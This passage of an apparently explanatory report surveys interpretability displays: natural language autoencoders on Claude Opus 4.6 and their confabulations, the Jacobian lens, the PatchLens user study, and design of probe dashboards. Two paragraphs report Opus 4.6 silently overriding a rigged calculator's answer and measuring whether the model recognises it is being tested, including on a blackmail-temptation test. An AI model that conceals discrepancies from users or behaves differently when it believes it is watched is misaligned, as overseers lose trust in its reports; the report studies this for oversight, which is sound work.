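In another example, Opus 4.6 is writing a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". At the line break, the description gives "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, rebuilt the activation from the edited text and steered the model towards it. The model then ended the poem with "mouse" or "house" in about half of the attempts. The description is useful here, but it also shows the main fault of these descriptions, which is invented detail. It quotes the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which is nowhere in the prompt.

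Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such inventions confabulations. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into claims and check each one against the original text. For Opus 4.6, the text supported about 64% of claims about its general theme, 28% of claims that named a person, place or other entity, and 24% of claims about specific details. Haiku sometimes misclassifies claims, so these rates are approximate, but the difference between themes and details is large.

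False claims in the descriptions are usually related to the text. For a passage about the historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, one description mentioned *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real source that the passage did not name. A viewer would find this mistake harder to notice than an unrelated one because it fits the passage's topic.

The researchers recommend four checks:

1. Read for themes and give little weight to names, quotations and numbers.
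2. Run the autoencoder on neighbouring tokens, because claims that recur are more likely to be true.
3. Compare the description with the original text, which is always available.
4. Confirm important conclusions with another method.

The second check provides weaker evidence than independent repetition would. The same verbalizer writes every description, and neighbouring activations are often similar, so it may repeat a mistake. The researchers also tried deleting claims one at a time to see whether the reconstruction got worse. On average, removing a true claim worsened it more than removing a false one, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims.

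The researchers illustrate the fourth check with one case. Opus 4.6 correctly calculated 491, received 492 from a rigged calculator and reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out its answer before using the tool, and also mentioned deception. An attribution graph confirmed the early calculation. The references to deception appeared only when the model was writing its answer, so the researchers interpreted them as a sign that it had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

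All the measured error rates concern claims about the text. Claims about what the model believes are the main reason to use the method, but nobody can check them against a known answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one such claim indirectly by counting how often descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 knew it was being tested. Such descriptions were more frequent on tests than in real use, and rewriting test prompts to look more realistic reduced their frequency or left it unchanged.

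The resulting percentages are still not probabilities that the model believes it is in a test. The researchers read descriptions at 50 randomly chosen tokens and flagged the whole transcript if any of them mentioned a test. If each description had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and the alarms were independent, 50 descriptions would flag about 5% of transcripts by accident:

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.049$$

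Reading more tokens would raise this rate even if the model stayed the same. The method can also miss cases. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, awareness appeared less often in the descriptions than in the model's written reasoning, probably because the 50 tokens seldom fell near the relevant sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise using the percentages only to compare tests or conditions.

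### A good reconstruction from false sentences

According to Anthropic's plain-language account of the method, the explanations become more informative as reconstruction improves. The paper's tests support this, although some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% on one classification task during training. The share of false claims in the explanations stayed about the same, and their writing got worse.

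Later experiments on Qwen2.5-7B suggest that the reconstruction score (FVE) is a poor guide to whether an autoencoder's claims are true. One autoencoder was given a warm start on summaries that Claude had been asked to make false. After full training, its FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an autoencoder with an ordinary warm start. But a judge found 0.7% of its claims to be true, compared with 7.6% of the other autoencoder's.

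The last paragraph of each description may explain how this is possible. It usually quotes the final token of the text, and Claude mostly got this token right even when told to write falsehoods. An autoencoder trained only on the last paragraphs reached 0.67. A few correct words may therefore be enough for a fairly good reconstruction, even if the rest of the description is almost entirely wrong.

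These experiments used one small, older model and a fifth as many training documents as Anthropic's comparable setup, so the exact rates may not apply to Claude. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder gave far more accurate descriptions even though its FVE was lower, at 0.61. Training also removed some faults from the summaries, including an irrelevant sentence about Carthage that the experimenters had added to each one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the warm start introduces unknown biases that they did not study carefully. They rely on agreement with other methods, which is stronger evidence than the reconstruction score.

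### Lists of words and finished sentences

The two methods give viewers different opportunities to go wrong.

| | Jacobian lens | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reading of one activation | Ranked list of single tokens | About 500 tokens of text |
| Stored part | One matrix per layer | Two trained language models |
| Computing for each reading | One matrix multiplication, then the output step | Writing the whole description |
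| Missing from the reading | Most phrases, and relations between words | How the model processes the information |
| Likely mistake by the viewer | Inventing a connection between the words | Believing an invented detail |
| Test by intervention | Swap two words | Edit the description and steer with the difference |

In the earlier example about ibuprofen and a blood thinner, again with invented readings, the Jacobian lens lists "bleeding", "doctor", "warning" and "no". One viewer might conclude that the model is about to answer no, warn about bleeding and advise seeing a doctor. Another might conclude that the model expects no bleeding and considers a warning or a visit to the doctor unnecessary. Both interpretations fit all four words, so a viewer can't choose between them from the list alone. Gurnee and colleagues describe this limitation with the words "spider", "legs" and "eight", which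 show that three concepts are present but not how the model connects them.

The autoencoder outputs, "The user is an elderly patient on warfarin who is worried about bleeding." This leaves less room for interpretation, but the question did not mention age, warfarin or worry. The model may have inferred these details, or the verbalizer may have added them because they often occur in similar texts. The wording doesn't show which happened, and any invented details make the description sound better informed.

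Viewers can tell that they are interpreting the cryptic list, but they can mistake a fluent sentence for a finished finding. Neither paper tested how people respond to these displays, so this risk of false confidence is a reasonable prediction rather than a measured effect. Public descriptions of the methods may increase the risk. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* notes that Anthropic's video about autoencoders describes the work as "mind reading". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the announcement of the Jacobian lens, opens with a comparison to consciously accessible human thoughts, although the paper takes no position on whether models have subjective experience.

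The descriptions become less well written during training, but tidying them up for a dashboard can remove information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewriting them to remove contradictions substantially lowered the reconstruction score, as did condensing them to two or three sentences. The contradictions are also useful to the viewer. If the user is described as a patient in one paragraph and a nurse in the next, the viewer can see that at least one detail is unreliable.

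The Jacobian lens takes little enough compute to run at every layer and position. A natural language autoencoder would have to generate about five million tokens of text to describe every token of a 10,000-token transcript, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical. Users of an autoencoder therefore have to choose which tokens to examine, and if they quote one striking description in a report, they should state how many others they read.

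## PatchLens and what non-experts conclude from a result

Unlike the makers of the Jacobian lens and of natural language autoencoders, Lincroft and colleagues studied how people respond to their display. Their browser tool, PatchLens, combines the logit lens with *activation patching*, an experiment in which the user copies an activation from one run of a model into another and sees whether the output changes. A workshop with one group shaped the tool's design, and the researchers then tried it on two other groups of people without a background in machine learning research.

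### Dragging the Eiffel Tower onto the Colosseum

The user starts with two prompts that differ as little as possible. In the PatchLens example, the source prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the target prompt is "The Colosseum is in the city of". Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct continues the first with "Paris" and the second with "Rome".

PatchLens draws a grid for each prompt, with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Each cell shows the token that the logit lens ranks first, and darker shading means a higher probability. Clicking a cell opens its ten highest-ranked tokens and highlights the earlier cells that could have influenced it. In the cell for "Tower" at layer 20, "France" ranks first and "Paris" third.

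The user then drags this cell to the other grid and drops it at the same layer on "um", the last piece of "Colosseum". Attention only looks backwards, so "um" is the first position at which the model has the whole name. The software runs the target prompt again with one replacement:

$$h_{20,\,\text{um}}^{\text{Colosseum}} \leftarrow h_{20,\,\text{Tower}}^{\text{Eiffel}}$$

The remaining layers compute as usual from the altered state. A third grid appears below the other two, with the inserted cell in blue, the later cells that changed in purple and the cells the patch did not reach in pink. The model's answer is now "Paris".

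### The narrow claim behind one patch

This result shows that, for this pair of prompts, the activation at one layer and position was enough to change the answer from Rome to Paris. It doesn't show that the model holds the location only there, or that the same layer and position would matter for the Sydney Opera House. Researchers normally repeat a patch across many layers, positions and prompt pairs. The target prompt has ten tokens and the model has 80 layers, so one patch tests only one of 800 combinations of layer and position.

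Lincroft and colleagues go slightly further and write that the learner establishes that the output depended on the tokens they read in the cell. But the drag moves the whole vector, and the logit lens shows only part of what the vector contains. The patch could have worked because of information about the Eiffel Tower that is not in the list of ten tokens. Swapping only the components for two words, as users of the Jacobian lens can, more closely tests whether a particular word mattered.

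Some patches have a guaranteed outcome, but the grid shows them like any other experiment. If the user copies the source's activation at "of" after the last layer to the same position in the target, the answer has to become "Paris", because the model computes its answer directly from that vector. The user learns nothing about how the model found the city. If the user instead replaces the activation at "um" after the last layer, the answer has to stay "Rome", because no attention step remains to carry information from "um" to "of".

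### Hidden limits and null results

Lincroft and colleagues note that each technique supports only a limited conclusion, and that its output doesn't show that limit. Experienced researchers add the qualifications themselves. A newcomer who sees "France" at layer 20 may decide that the model is thinking about France, and one who sees the answer change to "Paris" may believe they have found where the model stores the fact.

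Null results cause a different problem. When a patch leaves the answer at "Rome", a researcher learns something about that cell and revises the experiment. To a learner, the same screen could mean that the prompts were bad or that the tool is broken. An unchanged answer has at least four possible causes:

| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The patched activation does not affect the answer | The model has already copied the location to a later token | Patch an earlier layer |
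| The effect is too small to change the top token | "Paris" rises from 1% to 30% (invented numbers), but "Rome" still ranks first | Open the ranked list for the last cell |
| The prompts are unsuitable | The source prompt does not produce "Paris" on its own | Run the source prompt alone |
| The patch did not run | The user missed the target cell, or the server failed | Look for the inserted cell and changed cells after it |

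Unsuitable prompts are common because the logit lens works best when the expected answer is a single predictable token. If a prompt ends at a sentence boundary, the model will probably predict punctuation, and if the answer is several tokens long, the grid shows only a fragment. Even a space at the end of the prompt can change the prediction. During the pilot, two participants lost confidence in PatchLens after such spaces produced misleading output. In this case the software was at fault, and the developers fixed it.

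A participant in the later study spent a long time dragging cells and wrote, "I don't think I got it to work". It is unclear from the comment whether the patch failed to run or ran without changing the answer, and the participant may not have known either. The grid's colours could have shown which had happened, but only to someone who had learned what they mean.

### Caveats in place and examples checked in advance

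Lincroft and colleagues want each view to explain together what a technique shows and what it does not. They argue that people will not read a caveat alongside a result if the tool delivers it separately. PatchLens therefore has a walkthrough for each part of the interface, and users can open a glossary and an explanation of the grid at any step. It also states the limits of the logit lens where the readouts appear. The developers accepted these limits because a lens that needs fitting, such as the Jacobian lens, would have restricted the choice of models.

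To avoid confusing null results, the PatchLens developers check every prompt in the guided activities in advance, so that a learner's first experiment clearly works. Users can still enter their own prompts at every step without finishing the activities first. The developers also turned down a request from the pilot for patches at several locations at once, because these would have been harder to understand.

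A guided path made up of successes, though, shows users what a successful patch looks like but not a null result. It may also lead them to expect the same success with their own prompts, as a gallery of good attribution graphs would. An activity could include one patch that is certain to do nothing, such as replacing "um" after the last layer, and explain why. Learners would then see a null result from a working tool before getting one of their own.

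### A workshop with 13 students and a pilot with 10

The design grew out of a workshop at which 13 philosophy graduate students ran the logit lens on Llama-3.1-8B from a programming notebook. Of the ten who finished the tutorial, nine found potentially interesting behaviour on prompts of their own. One student, looking for gender stereotypes, entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". In the middle layers "steward" ranked highly, but the final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student did not know how to draw a general conclusion about the model from this result, which was reasonable after a single prompt.

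Other students declined to give an opinion of the technique, or said they trusted it because of conversations with the instructors. Several asked for a way to test whether the model uses what the lens displays, so the developers added patching.

Some students became less confident that they could explain how a model writes text. These students had been the most confident at the start, and Lincroft and colleagues interpret the drop as a healthy correction. It could also be regression to the mean, since people who give an unusually high rating once tend to give a lower one the next time.

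In the pilot, ten philosophy students from a later year used the first complete version for two hours. Nine filled in a standard usability questionnaire, and the average score was 51.9 out of 100, well below the usual benchmark of 68. Several students forgot the difference between the two techniques, although an instructor had explained it at the start of the session. In response, the developers added a link to an explanation in each view. The students' forgetting is the closest that the developers' own observations come to supporting the rule about placement, but it involved only a handful of people, and there was no comparison group.

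### The comparison with Transformer Explainer

For the main study, Lincroft and colleagues recruited adults online who had no formal background in AI. The final analysis included 61 people, 32 assigned to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer, a popular web page that teaches how a transformer is built by running GPT-2 in the browser. Participants explored their tool and then answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text.

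| Measure | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Median mental demand (0 to 10) | 7 | 8 |
| Average self-rated understanding (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |

PatchLens users scored 1.22 points lower than Transformer Explainer users, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.78 points lower to 0.34 points higher, so the study does not settle which tool taught more. The interval is consistent with a substantial advantage for Transformer Explainer but at most a small one for PatchLens. The Transformer Explainer group was also more interested in learning about AI at the start. About a quarter of the difference in scores comes from one question that used the word "weights", which the PatchLens activities never taught.

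The difference in prompts is much larger. PatchLens users wrote 78 different prompts of their own, often by adapting one from the tutorial. After an activity about what a model can remember, one user tried "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday". However, PatchLens displays nothing until the user runs a prompt, and each unit of its tutorial suggests one to write, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already in place. The result shows that people will experiment when a tool asks them to and shows them how, but not that they are more curious about grids than about diagrams.

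Of the four experience measures, only mental demand differed clearly between PatchLens and Transformer Explainer users. If we picked one person at random from each group, the PatchLens user would be more likely to report the lower demand, by 38 percentage points (95% interval 12 to 61). The $p$-value of 0.009 also passes a Bonferroni correction for four measures. PatchLens users complained more about operating the interface, while Transformer Explainer users complained more about technical terms.

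PatchLens users answered 57% of the questions correctly and Transformer Explainer users 67%, but both groups rated their own understanding about equally. Lincroft and colleagues converted the five-point ratings to percentages to compare them with accuracy. By this measure, PatchLens users rated themselves above their accuracy on six of nine topics, and Transformer Explainer users on one. This may be a sign of overconfidence, but the conversion is arbitrary, because a rating of 3 out of 5 does not mean that someone expects to get half the questions right. Fifteen participants gave all nine topics the same rating.

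### What the study did not test

The study's 13 questions covered topics such as whether a chatbot looks up its answers and why it can state falsehoods. None covered what a logit lens readout or a patch establishes, so the study did not directly measure how often PatchLens users drew too strong a conclusion from a patch.

The study also did not test the placement of caveats, because every PatchLens user had the same explanations in the same places, and the comparison group used a different tool with different content. Lincroft and colleagues acknowledge that they varied many properties at once, and that the current version of PatchLens only partly meets their requirement to state a patch's limits next to its result. They tested knowledge only once, right after the session, so they cannot say how much anyone learned or how long the knowledge lasted.

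A direct test would give everyone the same tool and the same patch. One group would see the caveat beside the result and another would see it in the introduction, and both would then choose the strongest conclusion that the patch supports. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other chose correctly, the number of people needed per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference would be roughly

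$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.6)}{(0.6 - 0.4)^2} \approx 94$$

or about three times as many as used PatchLens in this study. A third group without any caveat would show whether the text helps at all.

### Data scientists who trusted the charts

Inexperience is only part of the problem. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists using two tools that predate the current generation of language models. Both tools chart how much each input, such as age or education, contributes to a model's prediction of whether someone has a high income.

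The researchers planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. They asked 11 data scientists at a technology company about the chart, and only four expressed suspicion. Another participant saw the jump and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six planted or built-in problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

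The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but their ratings of whether it was ready for use were not measurably lower. About two thirds of all respondents gave a favourable rating. No more than 5.6% could correctly say what the score axis on any of the charts meant.

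All participants had access to a tutorial that explained the scores. This fits the argument that an explanation in a separate document does little good, but Kaur and colleagues had no comparison group with the same explanation printed on the chart. Experience helped somewhat, since people who had worked with machine learning longer read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to put the model to use.

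### Whether explanations and warnings help

A short description next to a chart may not be enough if it covers only what the chart shows. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning, four kinds of explanation for a model that predicts disease risk. One was a chart of how important each biomarker is to the model overall, with a sentence beside it explaining this. Participants understood the chart's message in 68% of cases. Far fewer realised that the chart does not show how much a biomarker affected an individual patient's result.

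Across the four kinds of explanation, between 50% and 85% of participants understood what was on the screen, but at most 39% recognised what was missing. Participants who were good at understanding what was shown were no better at recognising what was missing. For two of the four explanations, participants who read too much into them were more confident than those who did not. Xuan and colleagues recommend stating the limitations explicitly, but did not test whether this works.

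A more recent experiment comes closer to such a test, although it concerns a chatbot's answers and not its internals. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge an AI's answers to difficult science and maths problems. Half of the answers were wrong, and each group of 25 participants saw something different alongside them.

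| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Arguments in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The group that saw arguments for and against accepted the fewest wrong answers, 46.9% compared with 54.2% in the group that saw no explanation. This would support showing a result's weaknesses beside it, but the evidence is weak. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so the difference has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points even if all the judgements are independent. In Palod and colleagues' figures, written reasoning raised the acceptance of correct answers but left the acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged, although they conclude that it increases misplaced trust.

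Research on warnings is mixed as well. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), experiments have found that simple disclaimers can be effective if they stay on the screen. Marking the uncertain words in an answer made people rely less on wrong answers, but it often slowed them down and did not reliably improve their judgement of when to trust the AI. Lessons before use have had conflicting results. Lincroft and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and on its limits did not stop people from following its wrong recommendations, and made them ignore more of the correct ones. They also cite a study by Clerc and colleagues in which a two-hour workshop made students better at judging responses. Putting caveats beside the result is therefore a sensible default, but it has not yet been properly tested.

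### Model size against live computation

The model that a tool runs also limits what its users can conclude. At the usual two bytes per weight, the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, takes up about 0.25 GB and fits easily in a browser. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB and one with 405 billion takes up 810 GB, which is far too much for an ordinary computer. Developers of teaching tools have therefore had to choose between running a small model live, showing stored results from a large one, and running a large one on somebody else's hardware.

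| Approach | Example | Model | Accepts the user's own prompts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live in the browser | Transformer Explainer | GPT-2 | Yes | Findings may not apply to larger models |
| Precomputed | AnimatedLLM | Several much larger open models | No | Users cannot try a new case |
| Live on a remote server | PatchLens | From GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-405B | Yes | The tool depends on an outside service |

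Even when a model is small, a tool may not let users experiment with it. LLM Visualization, a three-dimensional tour of a tiny GPT, uses a fixed prompt so that it can display every calculation. AnimatedLLM plays back stored traces. It needs no server to run a model, so it can keep working for years, but a viewer who suspects that an example is unusual cannot check. PatchLens sends its prompts to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared research service that hosts large open models.

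*Interpretative Interfaces* (Benabdallah, 2026) describes a prototype that traces how a token's representation changes from layer to layer. It runs the smallest GPT-2 on a separate backend, so a tool that uses a server doesn't necessarily use a large model. Benabdallah argues that people understand a system better by manipulating it than by receiving explanations, which tend to discourage questions and sound authoritative. Her paper has no user data. In the PatchLens study, people who could manipulate a model's activations wrote more prompts but did not score higher on the test, which gives her idea only limited support.

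Even a model with 405 billion weights differs from the assistants that people use every day. The base versions are not trained to follow instructions, and none of the hosted models has a chatbot's memory or web search. PatchLens explains these differences on its opening slides because workshop participants had doubted that they could learn anything from the technique about the chatbots they knew.

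A remote service adds one more way for an experiment to fail without an obvious reason, and a newcomer may mistake an overloaded server for a patch that did nothing. The prompts in PatchLens's guided activities are known in advance, so the site could store their results and show them, marked as precomputed, whenever the service is down. For users' own prompts, it would need an error message that is clearly distinct from a null result.

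## How to design the display of a single reading

Someone who asks about ibuprofen and a blood thinner sees only "This prompt is about medicine: 0.85" on the medicine probe's panel. From testing the probe, its makers already have most of what the panel should show, and they can improve the display in five steps.

### From 0.85 to a complete panel

They start by replacing the raw score with the calibrated value and its interval, 72% (58–83%). They print the underlying count beside it: 36 of 50 test prompts with similar scores were medical. From the count, readers can see that 72% is a share of similar prompts and that the sample was small. In a workshop with 11 data journalists, reported in *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (Garro, Wisbar and colleagues, 2026), one participant suggested a similar format for election polls, with the average first and the range in brackets, to make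 them easier to compare. They move the raw score, 0.85, to a detail view for people who want to compare versions of the probe.

The second step adds the accuracy of probes on 20 random networks, which ranged from 68% to 77%. This range belongs on the same axis as the probe's own accuracy, 86% (82–89%), where the viewer can see that the two don't overlap. If the makers drew it under the reading instead, 72% would fall inside it, and a viewer would conclude that an untrained network does just as well. But the range describes accuracy over all test prompts, while 72% is the share of medical prompts among those with similar scores. To get a null baseline for the reading itself, the makers would have to run the ibuprofen question through each random network, using that network's own probe and calibration, which would add 20 runs for every live prompt.

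A scope note comes next, such as "Layer 20 contains information about the topic. We have not tested whether the model uses it." The note should address the mistake viewers are most likely to make, and it has to stay true when they change a setting. *SRT Showcase*, a public demo that reads the internal state of the model Qwen-2.5-7B, describes its instrument as a microscope that doesn't change the model's answer. However, one of its settings feeds the instrument's readout back into the model, so viewers can't rely on that description when the setting is on.

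In the fourth step, the software checks the prompt against the known failure conditions and shows the ones that apply. The ibuprofen question passes the language check because it is in English, like the test prompts. But it is also phrased as a question, and the makers have not ruled out that the probe responds to that phrasing. The correct figure also depends on where the panel runs. Half of the test prompts were medical, but if only 5% of everyday prompts are, the correct figure is about 12%. Makers who know that their panel will be used on everyday prompts should put the 12% in the main line rather than in a footnote, because the main figure would otherwise be six times too high.

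The last step adds the provenance label. The table shows the whole panel, with invented version numbers and dates.

| Part | Text on the screen | Mistake it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | About medicine: 72% (58–83%) | Taking the raw 0.85 for a probability |
| Basis | 36 of 50 test prompts with similar scores were medical | Taking the interval for a range of possible topics or scores |
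| Method | Accuracy 86% (82–89%); same method on 20 untrained networks: 68–77% | Crediting the whole result to the model's training |
| Scope note | Layer 20 contains information about the topic. We have not tested whether the model uses it. | Treating the reading as an explanation of the answer |
| Conditions | English: tested. Question form: not tested. Assumes that half of all prompts are medical. | Relying on the reading where the makers have not checked it |
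| Provenance | Live, 3 March, 14:05. Your prompt. Model version 3, probe version 2, calibrated in January. | Confusing this reading with an older or selected one |

### What a provenance label records

A full label should contain enough information for someone else to repeat the reading:

- the state, which is live, cached, precomputed or frozen;
- the exact model and version;
- the version of the method, including any stored part such as a probe, dictionary or lens;
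- the data used to fit and test that part;
- the date of the reading, and separately the date of each stored part;
- the random seed and other settings;
- who chose the input, and from how many candidates.

It is easy to forget to say how the example was chosen. If the makers tried 200 prompts and put the clearest one on the front page, the label should read "chosen by us from 200".

The "Data" entry should give more than the dataset's name. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) also includes the data's source, how it was collected, every transformation and who changed it. For the medicine probe, this would show who labelled the 2,000 training prompts and whether anyone removed ambiguous ones. A probe trained without ambiguous prompts may do poorly on the question about "the white ones and the blue ones".

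Operators at nuclear power plants see some values that come straight from a sensor and others that a computer has calculated. *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recommends making the difference visible. Its example is a tank with no flow sensor at the inlet, where software can calculate the flow from the changing water level. If the level sensor is faulty, the calculated flow is wrong too. The medicine panel's 72% is also calculated, from an activation, a probe and a calibration table, and a fault in any of them can make it wrong.

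Software should fill in the label, since people forget to update text they typed by hand. The sidebar in *Traceable by Design* reads its details directly from the files that each run produces. Older results may have no such files, so the monitoring dashboard in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper on training DeepSeek-V4 models, shows how certain each link in a run's history is. It distinguishes links that a written record confirms from links that the software inferred, for example from a file's location, and it marks runs that predate the system as "missing". A label for model internals could likewise print "seed not recorded", so that nobody assumes the default.

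### Frozen displays in control rooms

*Guidelines for Designing User Interface Software* (Smith and Mosier, 1986) gives four rules for displays that update themselves. Users should be able to freeze the display to study it. A label should remind them that it is frozen. The system should warn them if a significant change occurs during the freeze. When they resume, the display should jump to the present, because continuing from the point of the freeze would leave it running behind events, which Smith and Mosier think could confuse people.

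The NRC includes the same four rules in NUREG-0700, its guidelines for reviewing control-room interfaces, last revised in 2020. The wording is so close that the NRC probably took them from Smith and Mosier, directly or through another document. Their inclusion therefore shows that the rules have lasted, but it is not independent evidence that they work.

A frozen control-room display is a live one that someone has paused, whereas a frozen result in this report is permanently tied to fixed versions. TalkTuner, whose percentages change during a conversation, is the closest equivalent to the control-room display. If a user pauses it at "male: 80%", it should show that it is paused and warn the user if the current reading has switched to female. The rules about labels and warnings also suit cached and frozen results, because the model or the probe may have changed since someone stored them.

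The makers have to decide which changes are significant enough for a warning, because users would soon ignore one that appeared after every software update. For the medicine panel, they could rerun the stored prompt after each update. If the reading moved from 72% to 74%, they would only need to add an entry to the detail view, but if it fell to 40%, they should show a warning beside the old value.

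| Event | What happens to the reading | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer edits the prompt without running it | It turns grey | "For your previous text" |
| The viewer runs the new prompt | A new reading replaces it | "Live", with the time |
| A colleague opens a shared link | The stored reading appears with its prompt | "Cached", with the date and a button to recompute |
| The makers update the model | A stored reading stays as it was | "Computed on version 3; current version is 4" |
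| The makers retrain or recalibrate the probe | A stored reading stays as it was | Both probe versions |
| Someone opens a frozen result cited in a paper | It never changes | "Frozen", with all versions and a link to a live run |
| The server fails | No reading appears | "No result: server unavailable" |

Viewers will most often see a stale reading after editing a prompt. If someone changes "ibuprofen" to "red wine" and the panel still shows 72% in full colour, the number appears to describe a sentence that the model has never processed.

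### Keeping a stored result from passing as live

A dashboard should not depend on people remembering to refresh it. HZI's *Model Accuracy*, a page from a German research centre, includes instructions to refresh its snapshot after updating the correct answers or importing new predictions. If users forget, the old accuracy stays on the screen. The snapshot is labelled "cached" in the page's heading but "precomputed" in the text below, so a visitor can't tell whether an earlier user requested the numbers or the makers prepared them.

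Software can detect most outdated results with a fingerprint. A *hash function* $H$ turns any input into a short code that almost certainly changes if any part of the input changes. The makers store each reading under the key

$$\text{key} = H(\text{prompt},\ \text{model},\ \text{probe},\ \text{calibration data},\ \text{settings})$$

When version 4 of the model replaces version 3, the key for the ibuprofen question changes, so the software finds no stored reading and has to compute one. If the key were the prompt alone, the software would find the old 72% and display it as current. Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, take a similar approach in a system for testing language models. They fix and hash each test plan, and their software blocks comparisons between values measured under different conditions.

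The key protects only against changes in the parts it includes, so it stays the same if a provider alters a remote model but keeps its name. A hash of the weights would reveal the change, but users of a remote model usually can't calculate one. They can instead rerun a few fixed prompts every day and investigate any change in the readings.

A server failure needs a different safeguard because the software may fall back on whatever it last stored. The simplest one is for the browser to send a random code with each request and show "live" only if the same code comes back with the reading. Otherwise, it shows the stored date or no reading. NRC guidance suggests displaying the date and time as a sign that a computer display is still working. But on a web page, a clock in the browser keeps running after the server has stopped, so the time has to come from the server's reply.

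During an outage, the dashboard can show a precomputed example with its own prompt, outside the area where live readings appear. The user's prompt should stay in the box with an error message beside it, so that nobody mistakes the example's result for a reading of that prompt. When a reading is only delayed, the NRC recommends confirming that the system has received the request and, if possible, showing how much time remains.

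### Rebuilding stored pages from their data

A label may name the right data while the page shows a different value, for instance because somebody corrected a number by hand. A *reproducible build* guards against this. The software generates the page from stored inputs, and the same inputs must always give exactly the same files.

NVIDIA's *Evidence Corroboration Dashboard* collects signed test results for computing clusters and rebuilds the whole site after every accepted change to its code. If a build is not reproducible, it fails and NVIDIA does not publish it.

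A dashboard of model internals is hard to reproduce exactly because graphics processors can return slightly different last digits when they run a model twice. The makers of the medicine panel can avoid this by saving the activations once and building the stored pages from the saved copy. They should print the date of the data on the page rather than the date of the build, which would make every build different. A separate test can run the model again and accept small differences, say up to 0.001 in the raw score.

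An exact rebuild shows that the page matches its inputs, but if the labels on the test prompts are wrong, the rebuild will reproduce the wrong calibration. NVIDIA makes a similar distinction for its signatures, which show who reported a result but not whether it is correct. NVIDIA also counts ten nightly runs by one party as a single source. By the same logic, repeating the medicine test ten times with the same 400 prompts adds no independent support for the 72%.

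### When to withhold a reading

Because the probe returns a number even for a meaningless activation, the makers have to decide when the panel should not show it.

The clearest case is a failed technical check. *LLM Infrastructure & Interpretability Platform*, a developer's account of a small testing tool, describes an early design in which one program sometimes read a file of activations before another had finished writing it. A probe applied to an incomplete activation would still give an ordinary-looking percentage. So would a probe made for another model version, which is why the Jacobian Lens Playground hides any lens that doesn't match its model.

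Inputs unlike the test data are harder to recognise. Some need only a simple rule, such as a check for the prompt's language. For others, the makers can measure how unusual the activation is:

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h - \mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation on familiar prompts, and the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how those activations vary around it. A departure from $\mu$ adds more to the distance in directions where familiar prompts hardly vary. With only 400 test prompts and thousands of numbers per activation, the makers can't estimate $\Sigma$ reliably, so they would first reduce the activations to a few dozen principal components. They could then flag any prompt whose distance exceeds that of 99% of familiar prompts. The probe can still be wrong when the distance is short, because it also makes mistakes on familiar prompts.

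If the medicine probe's accuracy had been 75%, inside the null range of 68% to 77% from the random networks, the makers would need to drop any claim that the model has learned to recognise medical questions. A clinic could still use the classification if the probe was well calibrated on the clinic's own prompts.

A dashboard should hold back some readings until repeated runs have shown how much they vary. Grynets and colleagues do this with a model's scores. They found that a language model acting as a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at a temperature of 0, a setting meant to minimise randomness. Language models also write feature labels and autoencoder descriptions, so dashboard makers could generate each one several times before showing it. The makers of the medicine probe would learn nothing new by repeating the calculation on one saved activation, because the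 formula always gives the same result.

When a display withholds a reading, it should show the reason. A viewer could take an empty panel to mean "not about medicine". A message such as "No reading: we have not tested this probe on Polish" prevents that. NVIDIA's dashboard gives "untested" and "failing" different labels and colours, and its documentation warns readers not to treat an untested check as a pass. The developer of the small testing tool shows the prompt templates for four sets of tests but no scores, and explains that the results so far come from small local models. The page also marks one set as built and three as designed, so visitors don't mistake a plan for a finished test.

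### The cost of silence and of too many warnings

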